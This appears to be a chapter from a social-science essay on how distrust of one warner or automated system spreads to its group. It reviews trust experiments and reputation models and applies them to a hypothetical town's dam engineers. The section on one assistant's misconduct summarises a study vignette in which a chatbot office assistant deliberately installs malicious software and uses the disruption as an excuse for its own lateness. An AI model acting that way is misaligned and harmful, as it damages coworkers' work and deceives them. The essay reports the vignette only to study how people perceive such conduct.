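The earliest experiments with several automated devices did not find system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Only people's trust in the faulty subsystem changed.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether separate voices would stop distrust from spreading. In their experiment, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant, with its own voice, in each room. Everything worked for the first 12 rounds. Over the next 48, the living-room system failed 40% of the time, and the assistant reported each failure. The table gives average trust in each room's system, out of 100,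 after each stage.

| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell clearly only in the living room, and the small declines in the other rooms were within the range of chance. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose by an average of 19 points, a contrast effect where the alarm experiments had found assimilation. The students had first rated perfect systems below 50 out of 100, so they may have been slowly learning how good those systems were. But students who heard four voices had the same opportunity to learn this, and their ratings did not rise.

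The result makes it less clear whether a shared identity helps or hurts the good parts, though it still seems to lead people to judge the parts in relation to one another. Lopez's team suggest two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. Earlier participants may have spread their distrust because they were under time pressure or had a difficult task, while the students could work at their own pace and set the lights by hand. A human-sounding voice may also change how people react.

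The students' behaviour also differed less than their opinions. After the living-room assistant began to fail, they used it less and the other assistants more, and the number of voices made no statistically reliable difference to this shift. A gap in trust ratings may therefore have little effect on what people do, at least when the worst outcome is the wrong lighting. Surveys of trust in warners may likewise reveal little about behaviour unless they include a question about whether people would act on the next warning.

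### Algorithms compared with people

*Algorithmic Transference* reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants in all, on whether people generalise more from a machine's failure than from a person's. In a typical experiment, participants read that an algorithm or a person employed by one American state had miscalculated benefits. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or person doing similar work for another state was to make mistakes.

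People expected more mistakes from the second algorithm than from the second person. In a nationally representative sample of 300, the averages were 4.8 and 4.3, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35). The difference was nearly the same in a sample of 202 people trained or working in computing and high technology (d = 0.34). It was larger in another experiment with 502 people (d = 0.55), where scores on a 16-question test about algorithms and artificial intelligence made no difference to how far people generalised. General knowledge of a field apparently does not stop people from judging its products as a group, perhaps because people with that knowledge still know little about the particular system an agency in Arkansas uses.

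The difference between algorithms and people depended on how uniform each group seemed. In a further experiment with 403 participants, Longoni and colleagues told some of them that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that these had very little in common. With that information, the ratings were 4.6 for the algorithm and 4.5 for the person, too close to tell apart. Without it, they were 5.3 and 4.4. The wording came close to telling participants not to group the algorithms together. Still, a general belief that algorithms are worse at the job would have left a gap between the two ratings, and the gap nearly disappeared.

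This suggests that a short, true statement about how members of a group differ can stop distrust of one from spreading to the others, which is encouraging for Brandt. Brandt could point out that the three engineers trained in different places and examined different structures. The claim would be less persuasive from Brandt, who has an interest in it, than from the experimenters. It would also be misleading if the three had used the same faulty survey.

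Human review had a similar effect. In another experiment, the second algorithm made only an initial calculation and a person made the final decision. The expected likelihood of mistakes was then 4.3, compared with 5.4 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.6 for a person. An outside check might also protect a warning from some of the distrust caused by another warner's failure, though the experiment involved software, not warnings.

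The spillover in these experiments affected people's plans as well as their opinions. People who had read about an algorithm's failure were less inclined to apply for disability benefits, family assistance or consumer protection if an algorithm would handle their case. The gap between them and people who had read about a person's failure ranged from about a quarter to half a standard deviation.

Everyone in the main comparisons had read about a failure. The experiments therefore show that people expect more trouble from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much either failure lowered trust. For human warners, how much one person's failure lowers trust in others matters more than the difference between people and machines, and that effect could be substantial or close to zero.

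### One assistant's misconduct

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a comparison condition with no failure. In its first experiment, 720 American participants read about an office assistant, described as either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software, which disrupted everyone else's work, and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants rated how likely the assistant was to commit various immoral acts on a seven-point scale, then did the same for human or chatbot assistants in general.

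The misconduct raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.9, and for human assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.5. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = .07). Spillover was weaker on the other measures, with a partial eta squared of 0.13 for the group's expected immoral behaviour, 0.06 for its expected good behaviour and 0.02 for how much moral concern its members deserved.

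We can roughly compare these figures with the share of Alder's loss that should pass to Brandt. Across the human and chatbot versions, the misconduct raised the guilty assistant's rating by an average of about 2.3 points and its group's rating by 1.0, so around 44% of the change reached the group. If the ratings measured accuracy, a spillover of that size would be justified for a class with an intraclass correlation of 0.44. Nobody knows the true correlation for office assistants, so we can't tell from this figure whether the participants overreacted.

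The human result shows that people generalise from one person's behaviour to others with the same job, which fills part of the gap that Longoni's experiments left. Manoli and colleagues suggest that personal assistants are a narrow category whose members seem alike, and people who warn of dam failures are a narrow category too. But the assistant in the story did harm on purpose, so the closest parallel is a warner who knowingly exaggerates. Distrust might spread less after an honest mistake.

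In the second experiment, which had 684 participants, the researchers named the assistant Ezal, a name that a pilot study had found neither strongly human nor strongly machine-like. They also widened the groups to "humans, in general" and "AIs, in general", and asked every participant about both. Ezal's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but it had no detectable effect on their opinion of humans in general. Yet participants judged the artificial Ezal less harshly than the human one.

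Manoli's team think the likely reason is that AIs, as outsiders, seem more alike than humans do. Another explanation, from the Bayesian account, is that people have met thousands of humans, so one more barely changes their view of the average human, whereas their view of AIs in general rests on far fewer cases. The experiment can't separate these explanations, or show which of its three changes protected the human group. It also had somewhat less statistical power than the first one, so it could have missed a small effect on opinions of humans.

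Both explanations predict that the damage from Alder's failure depends on the category the town uses. If the town groups Alder with "engineers", whom it knows from its bridges, roads and power lines, one bad forecast should hardly affect trust in them. The damage should be greater if the town sees Alder as one of three "dam doomsayers", because it knew little about any of them until the river rose.

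## Why distrust of a group can outlast the members who caused it

The town's distrust could continue after Alder, Brandt and Costa retire. In the earlier example, the town dismissed Dunne, who qualified ten years after the flood. The experiments with alarms and assistants were too short to show how likely distrust is to last this long, but Tirole's model of corruption shows how it could. In the model, newcomers who inherit distrust have less to gain from honesty, so many of them become dishonest and the distrust of them becomes justified.

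### Careful warners, exaggerators and opportunists

Applied to warnings, the model has three types of warner. Careful warners (share a of the class) never exaggerate, habitual exaggerators (share b) always do, and opportunists (share g) have no objection to exaggerating but care about how it affects their reputation. Each period, every warner issues a warning to a new listener. Some warners then leave, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace them.

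The listener either acts on the warning or discounts it. A warner gains B if the listener acts and a smaller amount, b₀, if not. Either way, exaggerating brings an extra gain, G, such as more attention. Before deciding, the listener looks into the warner's past. If the warner has ever exaggerated, the listener finds out with probability x, however often it happened. Otherwise the record looks clean. The listener can't tell how long the warner has been active.

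In the example below, 30% of warners are careful, 10% are habitual exaggerators and 60% are opportunists. Listeners detect past exaggeration half the time. A warner gains 0.3 in each period they exaggerate, and 1 when a listener acts on a warning instead of discounting it. A warner has a 90% chance of staying active for another period and is slightly impatient, so a gain next period is worth 0.855 (the discount factor δ) of the same gain now.

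In the model, warnings can go wrong only by being exaggerated, so a warning's credibility is the probability that it is not exaggerated. Listeners act on a warning only if its credibility is above 80%. That threshold makes sense if acting on an exaggerated warning does four times as much harm as acting on a careful one does good.

### Two states that sustain themselves

An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour alone. In the trusting equilibrium, opportunists take care and only habitual exaggerators mislead. Of those, a share Y = 1 − 0.9x, or 55%, have clean-looking records because they are new or because the listener missed their past. A clean record therefore earns credibility of

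(a + g) ÷ (a + g + bY) = 0.9 ÷ 0.955 ≈ 94%.

This is above 80%, so listeners act. Opportunists stay careful if G is less than δx(B − b₀), which is true here because G is 0.3 and the right side is 0.43. Over a whole career, an opportunist who constantly exaggerated would gain 2.07 but lose 2.95 from being believed less.

In the distrustful equilibrium, all the opportunists exaggerate. A clean record then earns only

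a ÷ [a + (b + g)Y] = 0.3 ÷ 0.685 ≈ 44%,

and listeners discount every warning. Exposure now costs nothing, because a warner with a clean record fares no better than a known exaggerator. Opportunists may as well take the 0.3. The careful 30% are still there, but listeners discount them with everyone else.

Both equilibria are possible with the same people and the same rewards. With these numbers, both exist when x is between about 0.35 and 0.99. Below that range, listeners detect too little exaggeration to deter opportunists, and the trusting equilibrium disappears. The distrustful equilibrium disappears only when detection is almost perfect, because some exaggerators are too new to have a past for listeners to detect.

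### One bad period

Suppose the class starts in the trusting equilibrium. In period 0, a public panic makes frightening claims so rewarding that every opportunist exaggerates. In period 1 the rewards return to normal.

The opportunists who exaggerated do not return to normal. They already have a past that half of all listeners will discover, and further exaggeration doesn't make discovery any more likely, so they carry on. In period n, a fraction 0.9ⁿ of them is still active. If every opportunist who arrived after the panic were careful, the credibility of a clean record would be

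[a + g(1 − 0.9ⁿ)] ÷ [a + g(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + bY + g(1 − x)0.9ⁿ].

| Periods after the panic | Highest possible credibility of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% |
| 3 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 7 | 75.5% |
| 9 | 79.6% |
| 10 | 81.2% |
| 20 | 90.0% |

So even if all the newcomers behave perfectly, listeners will discount clean records until period 10. An opportunist who arrives in period 1 can expect to be ignored for at least nine periods. Exaggerating throughout a career still gains 2.07, but the loss from exposure now begins only in period 10, by which time the opportunist may have left. Valued in period 1, that loss is at most 0.84, so the opportunist exaggerates. Tirole's condition is stricter because it includes only the gains made before trust could return, but here those gains are 1.56, still more than 0.84.

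Opportunists who arrive in period 2 find, as the previous newcomers did, that all their elders have exaggerated, so they exaggerate too. Every later generation does the same. The recovery in the table therefore never happens, and credibility stays at 44%. After 44 periods, fewer than 1% of the people who exaggerated in the panic are still active, but listeners still discount everyone's warnings.

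### Why a quiet period does not repair it

Suppose that in period 1 an outside authority, perhaps an editor who checks every claim, stops all the opportunists from exaggerating. In period 2 the checks end. The recent arrivals have truly clean records, but listeners can't tell them from older opportunists whose past exaggerations they haven't discovered, and those older opportunists start exaggerating again. A recent arrival still faces eight periods of distrust. The loss from exposure has risen from 0.84 to 0.98, still far below 2.07, so the recent arrivals exaggerate too.

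With these numbers, the quiet has to last six periods. By then only three periods of distrust remain, and the loss from exposure reaches 2.16. This makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it, because warners have no reason to hold back if they expect the newcomers after them to exaggerate.

One period of damage takes at least six periods to repair, though Tirole presents this kind of asymmetry as an example, not a general result. A firm in the same position could dismiss its whole workforce and start again, but a group of warners has no employer who could replace them all.

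### Which assumptions matter for warners

Newcomers inherit distrust only if listeners don't know who was active during the panic. That is plausible for customs officers but less so for warners, who leave dated publications. If the town knew that Dunne was still at school when Alder made the forecast, it could judge Dunne's generation separately. In the example, a warner known to be new would have 90% credibility as long as the opportunists among the newcomers were careful, and being judged separately would give them good reason to be. The town could still expect them to be careless and turn out to be right, but the old offence would no longer force that outcome. Dunne's best defence may therefore be to show that he or she started after the panic.

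Making exaggeration easier to trace helps in a similar way. If listeners detected past exaggeration 80% of the time instead of 50%, a warner with a clean record could earn just over 80% credibility by period 3. Newcomers would then lose more than they gained by exaggerating, and the class could recover from its bad period.

Whether distrust lasts also depends on how likely a warning must be to be right before listeners act on it. The town needed to give Brandt's warning only a one-in-three chance before repairing the gates. Listeners with a threshold that low would act on a clean record even if every opportunist exaggerated, since 44% would be enough. Opportunists would then have a reputation worth protecting, and the distrustful equilibrium could not last. Permanent distrust is therefore mainly a danger where precautions cost a lot compared with the harm they prevent, because otherwise listeners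 can keep acting on warnings from a class they mostly disbelieve.

The largest difference is that agents in this model get a bad record only by choosing to cheat, so a discovered exaggeration proves that a warner is not careful. A failed warning does not prove this, because a careful warner can also fail through bad luck.

### Noisy records and drifting costs

In Levin's model, each worker has a good or bad record, which can change after every job. High effort makes a good record more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a diligent worker can get a bad record through bad luck and later recover. Some workers never work hard, and the rest do if the benefit is worth the effort.

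Suppose three-quarters of warners are capable of careful checking. A warner who checks has an 80% chance of a good record, and one who doesn't has a 40% chance. If the capable ones have all been checking their claims, a warner with a good record has an 86% chance of being capable, and one with a bad record has a 50% chance. If nobody has been checking, both figures are 75%, because the records reflect only luck. Warners therefore gain most from a good record when their class already has a good reputation, and they have little reason to earn one when records in their class have meant nothing.

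If the cost of effort never changes, the model can have up to three steady states. In one, nobody makes an effort. In another, every capable worker does. In the third, workers with good records make an effort to keep them, while those with bad records don't think it's worth trying to improve.

Levin then lets the cost drift at random. It can occasionally become so high that nobody would make an effort, or so low that every capable worker would, whatever the others did. These extremes limit how optimistic or pessimistic anyone can reasonably be about the future, and under some further assumptions only one equilibrium remains. In that equilibrium, workers make an effort if the cost is below a certain level, which is higher when more of the capable workers in the group have good records.

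Two groups can therefore find it equally hard to check warnings today and behave differently because of their past. Suppose checking becomes harder because a data source closes. A well-regarded group may keep checking, since people still believe members with good records. If the source reopens, a distrusted group may not increase its checking at all. In a related version of the model about workers' training, Levin shows that an improvement in resources large enough to sustain a group with a good history can be too small to rescue one with a bad history. A grant for better evidence might likewise keep a trusted group careful but have no visible effect on a distrusted one, which an evaluator could mistake for proof that its members cannot improve.

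Distrust in this model can persist for a very long time, but it isn't permanent. The cost of effort will eventually drift low enough for capable members to start working again, whatever the group's reputation. Their records then improve, which makes further effort worthwhile even if the cost rises somewhat. The model doesn't indicate how long the wait would be for any real class of warners.

### When the class has done nothing wrong

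Tirole's model begins with all the opportunists misbehaving at once. In Levin's, the group is so large that individual luck averages out, and its reputation changes only as members change how hard they work. Neither model starts with one honest failure, but in a group of only three dam engineers, such a failure can be most of what the public knows about the group.

A misunderstanding could lead to the same trap even if nobody exaggerated in period 0. Suppose listeners took Alder's bad luck as a sign that all the opportunists had exaggerated. They would discount clean records for at least nine periods. During that time the opportunists would have no reason to take care, so they would start exaggerating, as listeners believed they already had.

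*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) gives a reason to think that distrust started by accident will end. Its model has two groups, each probably peaceful but possibly hostile. Peaceful acts sometimes look hostile, and each generation sees only the other group's latest act, so a single misreading can start a run of retaliation whose origin nobody remembers. As time passes, it becomes more likely that a misreading has happened at some point, even between peaceful groups. The conflict therefore becomes weaker evidence that the other group is hostile, until one generation risks a peaceful act.

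Suppose each group thinks the other has a 10% chance of being hostile, and that it misreads a tenth of peaceful acts. One hostile-looking act at the start raises that estimate to 53%. The estimate falls to 21% after five periods of possible misreadings and to 19% after six. If people are willing to try cooperation once it is below 20%, the conflict ends by then. If they misread only a hundredth of peaceful acts, the conflict could last 59 periods with the same cutoff, because each apparent act of hostility is much stronger evidence. A group that rarely makes honest errors may therefore be distrusted longest after it makes one.

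Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model applies only loosely to warners, since warners and listeners aren't two armies and the people in the model act too briefly to build a reputation. But it helps show where the two accounts differ. Its peaceful groups never became worse, so trusting them again succeeds unless the other side really is hostile. In Tirole's model, the old offenders are still exaggerating, so listeners who try trusting again too early are often misled. Whether a distrusted class of warners can recover by being given another chance depends on whether its members have lowered their standards since the failure.

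### When nobody checks

Distrust can also last because people who stay away are less likely to notice any improvement. Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, models this for a single agent whose customers stay away after bad conduct. Improving may then not be worth the agent's effort, while an agent with identical abilities and a good reputation works hard to keep that reputation.

Suppose an audience's attention is worth 1 a period to a warner, gains next period count for 0.9 times as much as gains now, and an ignored warner who takes care has a one-in-ten chance of being noticed. The trap then exists if the burden of taking care is between 0.47 and 0.9 a period. Above 0.50 in that range, it is the only equilibrium, provided that people's underlying character rarely changes, so a change in expectations alone would not get anyone out of it. If the chance of being noticed rises to one in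 two, the trap exists only if the burden is between 0.82 and 0.9.

This describes the quality of a warner's reasoning well. If the town has stopped reading dam engineers' reports, nobody will see how careful Dunne's measurements are, and a sloppy report would have served as well. It describes outcomes less well, because a warning about a near danger is tested more clearly when people ignore it than when they act on it. If the town ignores Dunne's warning about the crack and the dam bursts, everyone will know that Dunne was right. A disaster may therefore end distrust of people who warn of near and visible dangers by proving one of them right, but people who warn about the distant future can't expect this.

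Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found that a firm's incentive to invest in quality depends on whether customers learn about it from good news or bad news. When they learn from good news, firms with poor reputations have the most reason to invest, and reputations tend to converge. When they learn from bad news, the incentive grows with reputation, so a firm with a poor reputation has little reason to improve it. A group of warners known mainly for its failed warnings is in the same position as a firm judged by bad news. Its reputation would have a better chance of recovering if newspapers reported the warnings that came true as prominently as those that didn't.

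### What forgetting does

The effect of forgetting depends on what listeners forget. If they remember that the group exaggerated but forget which members did it, they are less able to judge each warner by their own record. A clean record then means less and being caught exaggerating is less of a threat, so the group's reputation is harder to recover.

Forgetting the bad period itself has the opposite effect. Suppose in period 1 all listeners have forgotten the panic and act on warnings from members with clean records, as before. Opportunists who arrive now take care because they have a reputation worth protecting. Listeners are too trusting at first, assuming 94% credibility when the true figure is 53%. But the old offenders gradually leave, and by period 10 the true figure has passed 80%, which justifies the listeners' willingness to act. Listeners therefore misplace their trust for nine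 periods, but the class is honest afterwards. No individual listener would choose this, because the harm comes immediately and later listeners receive most of the benefit.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, reach a similar conclusion about individual records. In their model, sellers' quality changes over time and buyers leave feedback. If the average seller is not worth buying from, permanent records eventually end all trade. Every seller has a bad period sooner or later, and one bad review puts a seller below an average that is already too low. Nobody buys from that seller again, so nobody discovers any improvement. Deleting old reviews can keep the market open. Negative reviews must still last long enough to keep bad sellers out of the pool of sellers without records. Positive reviews should expire quickly so that good sellers return to that pool and raise its average.

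The advice may not suit warners, because the result depends on buyers learning a seller's quality after each purchase. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo note that an earlier model by Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi supports the opposite policy for borrowers, which is to forget defaults and keep records of successful repayments. The only conclusion the two models share is that a permanent record of failures can do harm.

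Distrust can persist when people misjudge records as well as when they forget them. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) models people who use one another's reputations to decide whether to cooperate in groups. Under some rules, a population can settle into either a high-reputation or a low-reputation state, and the low one is hard to leave. This could happen only when people mistook good acts for bad ones much more often than the reverse. Mistaking some bad acts for good helped a population with very low reputations leave the low state. Warners probably face mostly the first kind of error, because an audience that counts a warning as a false alarm when the harm was averted is treating good conduct as bad.

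### What new evidence does

The distrust in these models applies to warnings that listeners cannot check themselves. Suppose the class is in the distrustful equilibrium, where a warner with a clean record has 44% credibility, and an independent inspector begins examining each warning before listeners decide whether to act. Every careful warning passes, and so does one in six exaggerated warnings. If a warner with a clean record gives a warning that passes, their credibility rises to 82%, which is enough for listeners to act.

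The inspection also changes what warners do. An opportunist with a clean record gains 1 at once by taking care. Exaggerating gains 0.3 plus a one-in-six chance of the same 1, or about 0.47. Taking care is better even for opportunists whose past can be discovered by half the listeners, who then ignore them (0.50 against 0.38). The inspector thus achieves in one period what would otherwise take six quiet ones, because warners no longer have to wait for the class's reputation to recover before taking care is worthwhile. Levine makes the same point about the single agent. If customers could see the agent's effort before deciding whether to buy, the agent would always make it and would not need a reputation.

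In Levine's model, there is also no trap if the agent chooses how hard to work after learning that a customer has come. If a town commissions a survey of the dam and commits to reading the result, Dunne has a reason to do the survey properly, even if the town still thinks poorly of people who warn about dams.

An inspector can check a wall for cracks within days. But for a harm that is decades away or has no precedent, there may be no test that careful warnings pass much more often than exaggerated ones. If exaggerated warnings passed half as often as careful ones, passing would raise a warning's credibility only from 44% to 61%, and listeners who require 80% before acting would still do nothing.

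## Why sharing a reputation weakens each member's reason to be accurate

In Tirole's model, listeners discover half of all past exaggerators, so each warner still has a personal record to protect. Many audiences know less about individual warners. If a town remembers only how accurate people who warn of dam failures have been as a group, a warner who exaggerates keeps the whole gain but shares the resulting loss of trust with the others.

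Suppose an author who exaggerates a warning gains g in attention, while the class loses L in credibility, split equally among its N members. The author bears only L/N of that loss, and so benefits from exaggerating whenever g exceeds L/N. The class as a whole loses whenever g is less than L. If g lies between L/N and L, each member gains by exaggerating even though it leaves the class worse off.

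Let g be 5 and L be 60. In a class of three, Alder would bear 20 of the loss, so Alder has good reason to check the drawings again. In a class of 20, Alder would bear only 3 and come out 2 ahead by not checking. If all 20 members reason this way and the losses add up, each of them gains 5 and loses 60.

The rule assumes that L stays the same as the class grows. This is reasonable if the audience judges the class by the average of many outcomes, since one failure among 100 moves the average a tenth as far as one failure among ten. It is less reasonable for a class with no history. When the town had never seen how a dam doomsayer's warning turned out, Alder's failure lowered trust in Alder by 10 percentage points, and extra colleagues would have increased the total damage without reducing Alder's share. The temptation to exaggerate should therefore grow with class size mainly in classes that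 have already issued many warnings.

### Reputation as a common resource

Winfree and McCluskey's model of untraceable apples formalizes this problem and includes the time shoppers take to learn. N identical growers sell at a price p(R) that depends on the group's reputation R. Growing an apple of quality q costs c(q), and each further improvement costs more than the last. Reputation moves toward the group's current average quality at speed k, and growers discount future profits at rate r.

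Consider a grower who improves quality slightly for a short time. The grower pays the full extra cost, c'(q) per unit of quality, where the prime means a rate of change. But the group's average rises by only 1/N as much, so reputation rises at a rate of k/N. The grower then earns a higher price, p'(R) per unit of reputation, until the improvement fades. Winfree and McCluskey assume that the other growers adjust their own quality one for one with reputation, so the improvement fades slowly, at a rate of only k/N. Allowing for discounting, it is worth (k/N)p'(R) ÷ (r + k/N) to the grower. Setting this equal to the extra cost gives the steady state:

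p'(R) = (1 + rN/k) c'(q).

A larger N makes quality effectively more expensive to each grower, so quality falls. The table shows the result for a simple case in which p(R) = R, c(q) = q²/2, growers discount the future at 5% a year, and k is 0.5, which means shoppers take two years on average to learn. It also shows what happens if the other growers keep their quality fixed whatever the group's reputation does.

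| Members | Quality if others follow reputation | Profit per member in that case | Quality if others do not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

If all 100 growers produced at 0.91, each would earn 0.50 instead of 0.09. None of them has a reason to start alone.

The last column may be the better guide. Winfree and McCluskey infer the one-for-one response from the fact that quality equals reputation in a steady state, but that doesn't show what growers would do if reputation moved away from the steady state. In this example, growers who expect no response from the others have no reason to respond themselves. Quality falls as the group grows under either assumption, but much faster without the response.

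Group size and delay have the same effect in the formula, because only the ratio N/k matters. Ten warners whose audience learns after an average of two years have the same incentive as one warner whose audience learns after an average of twenty. If the average lag is fifty years, quality is 0.29 for a lone warner and 0.04 for each of ten. People who warn about the distant future therefore have a weak reputational reason to be careful, even if they share their reputation with nobody.

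The interests of Washington's growers diverged in this way. Apples lose acid and crispness after about nine months in storage, so the industry lobbied for a state law that generally banned selling the previous year's crop as fresh after 1 October. A packing house, Evans Fruit Company, challenged the law as unconstitutional, and a county judge ruled in its favour in September 2002. Winfree and McCluskey also cite an analysis of sales from 1996 to 1999, which found that Washington apples had a good but declining reputation. The decline fits the model, but the analysis can't show that the group's size caused it, because it covered only one large group.

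*Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality* (McQuade, Salant and Winfree, 2009) applies a later model to international trade. The model predicts that countries with more exporting firms sell worse goods at lower prices, and that quality rises if shoppers can at least see which country a product came from. By the same reasoning, warners should be more careful if the public sees them as several small groups rather than one large one. Under other conditions, a shared name can strengthen incentives, as *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) found for two firms in the short run.

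### Why a threat to the whole class deters so little

Winfree and McCluskey considered whether growers could discipline one another by threatening to lower their quality for a time if the group's reputation fell below an agreed level. A grower who cheated would then suffer with the rest. They doubted that this would work in Washington, where there are so many growers. An audience that stops believing anyone who predicts a dam failure after too many failed warnings imposes a similar punishment, whether or not it intends to.

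*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that luck makes such threats fail in large groups. Suppose a public signal shows only whether every member of a class was careful. Without luck, one careless member would always change the signal, so the threat of collective distrust could discipline a thousand members as well as three. But if careful warners still fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that nobody in a class of 100 fails is about 1 in 38,000. The town would then withdraw its trust almost every year whatever Alder did, so Alder would gain almost nothing by being careful.

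The town could be more lenient. If it withdrew trust only after more than 10 failures among the 100, bad luck alone would trigger the punishment 42% of the time, and one more failure would change the outcome 13% of the time. If it waited for more than 20, bad luck would trigger the punishment only about once in 1,200 periods. But one more failure would then change the outcome only about once in 1,000 periods, so the punishment would have to be nearly 130 times as heavy to deter Alder equally well.

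As the group grows, the town must adopt increasingly lenient rules, because stricter ones would punish careful members too often for the little deterrence they added. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the punishment must then grow exponentially with the size of the group. The punishment can't be worse than losing all the future benefits of the group's good reputation, and members care about that loss only as much as they care about the future. Collective punishment can therefore motivate a large group only if its members' patience, roughly the number of future periods that matter to them, also grows exponentially with the group's size.

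This limit applies whenever an audience raises and lowers its trust in all members together, even if it sees each member's outcomes perfectly, so better records would not remove it.

Random auditing works much better. Suppose a newspaper picks 10 of the 100 warners at random each year and reports how each one's warnings turned out. Alder has a 10% chance of an audit whatever the others do. If exaggerating gains 5 and an audit always exposes it, any personal loss above 50 is enough to deter Alder. The same loss would work for 10,000 warners if the newspaper audited 1,000 of them. If it could still afford only ten audits, the loss would have to exceed 5,000, so the required loss grows only in proportion to the number of warners. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random auditing requires warners to be only slightly more patient than the minimum for any method that gives the public the same amount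 of information. Some careful warners would suffer because an audit caught an unlucky failure, but their colleagues would not.

Large groups that do cooperate seem to rely on penalties for individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky point to the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales and can impound rule-breakers' syrup or, ultimately, seize their farms. Its members don't appear to follow the rules out of fear that one cheat will start a price war.

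The proof requires each member's luck to be at least partly independent of the others'. If all the engineers rely on one river survey, they share much of their luck, and Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open how far the results would still hold. They also note that nobody has yet tested their prediction that targeted penalties work far better than collective ones in large groups, even when information is scarce.

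Targeted penalties may also fail if some members can't be deterred. In an earlier model, *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023), Sugaya and Wolitzky found that voluntary contributions to a public good are impossible in a large population when some people never contribute, even if individuals can be rewarded with payments. The result holds when a person who refuses to contribute is guaranteed more than the population's average payoff. A habitual exaggerator who benefits from the class's good reputation without checking anything could be in that position.

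### An experiment with anonymous sellers

In these models, people calculate their own advantage and expect others to do the same. Huck and Lünser (2007), in *Group Reputations*, tested whether real people manage to build a shared reputation anyway. They put 144 students into groups of four buyers and four sellers, and a computer paired buyers with sellers at random in each of 30 rounds.

If the buyer declined to buy, the buyer earned 20p and the seller 15p. If the seller supplied high quality, the buyer earned 30p and the seller 25p. If the seller supplied low quality, the buyer earned 5p and the seller 50p. A seller could therefore double the earnings from a sale by supplying low quality, but would depend on buyers' willingness to buy again.

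Six groups played under each of three conditions. In one, buyers could not tell sellers apart but saw how all four of the group's pairings ended in each round. In another, sellers had labels, but buyers saw only the results of their own dealings. In the third, sellers had no labels and buyers saw only the results of their own dealings.

| What buyers could see | Buyers who bought | Purchases that were high quality | Pairings that ended in high quality |
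|---|---|---|---|
| The group's record | 38% | 41% | 18% |
| Own dealings, labelled sellers | 31% | 59% | 19% |
| Own dealings, unlabelled sellers | 21% | 19% | 5% |

Giving sellers a group record roughly doubled the share of high-quality purchases and nearly doubled trust, compared with leaving them anonymous with no public record. Many sellers protected the group's good name even though each received only a quarter of the benefit. *Group Reputations, Stereotypes, and Cooperation in a Repeated Labor Market* (Healy, 2007) offers one explanation. Its model predicts that anonymous workers will cooperate in the early rounds if employers think members of the group resemble one another, and its experiments support this.

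The success was limited, however. Buyers needed high quality at least 60% of the time to gain from buying, so those who relied on the group's record would have earned more by never buying. Quality was higher when sellers had labels, as the free-riding argument predicts, but with six groups in each condition the difference was only marginally significant (p = .075). It was higher even though buyers who saw labels learned one result per round instead of four. Huck and Lünser mention earlier research in which everyone could see the full history of every pairing, and trade worked better still.

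In one group with a shared record, buyers bought nothing for two rounds, then two of them bought and both got low quality. A seller supplied high quality in the next round, but demand stayed near zero for the rest of the game. By then sellers had almost nothing to gain by improving the group's reputation.

Four sellers is a small group. In the version of their paper published in 2010, Huck and Lünser reported that trust broke down in larger groups, and they were optimistic only about small ones. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite another experiment, by Camera, Casari and Bigoni, in which larger groups also cooperated less. But Artinger and Vulkan, in *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?*, found that cooperation was about the same in groups of 4 to 100 players. Their players received no feedback, so nobody could build a reputation. Together, the experiments suggest that a shared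 reputation affects people's behaviour less in larger groups, and that group size alone does not make people less cooperative.

### Warners who sign their work

Warners, unlike the growers in the model, usually sign their work, and even a little traceability makes a large difference. Suppose the audience connects an exaggerated warning to its author one time in ten, in which case the author bears the whole loss of 60, and otherwise blames the class. In a class of 100, the author can expect to lose

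0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 60/100 ≈ 6.5,

which is more than the 5 that exaggerating gains. Without traceability the author's share would be only 0.6. However large the class becomes, the expected loss never falls below 6.

*Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) models such a mixed case, assuming that inspections reveal some high-quality products while the market judges the rest by their group's reputation. Washington's apple trade is also mixed. Large packing houses such as Stemilt Growers add their own stickers, while smaller producers who use only the state's label can still cut costs at the group's expense. The best-known warners have the most to lose personally, because people remember who they are and they receive much of the class's publicity. An author who accounts for 40% of that publicity might bear 40% of a shared loss, whatever the size of the class, while an obscure warner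 hoping for a first headline has much less to lose.

Signing a warning also helps its author gain from exaggerating. Journalists know whom to interview in the week of publication, but twenty years later their readers may remember only that "experts" predicted a flood. Even if readers remember the author as often as in the example, at a discount rate of 5% a year the later loss of 6.5 counts as only about 2.5 at publication, so exaggerating again benefits the author. Traceability should therefore discourage exaggeration much more when the outcome is a season away than when it is decades away.

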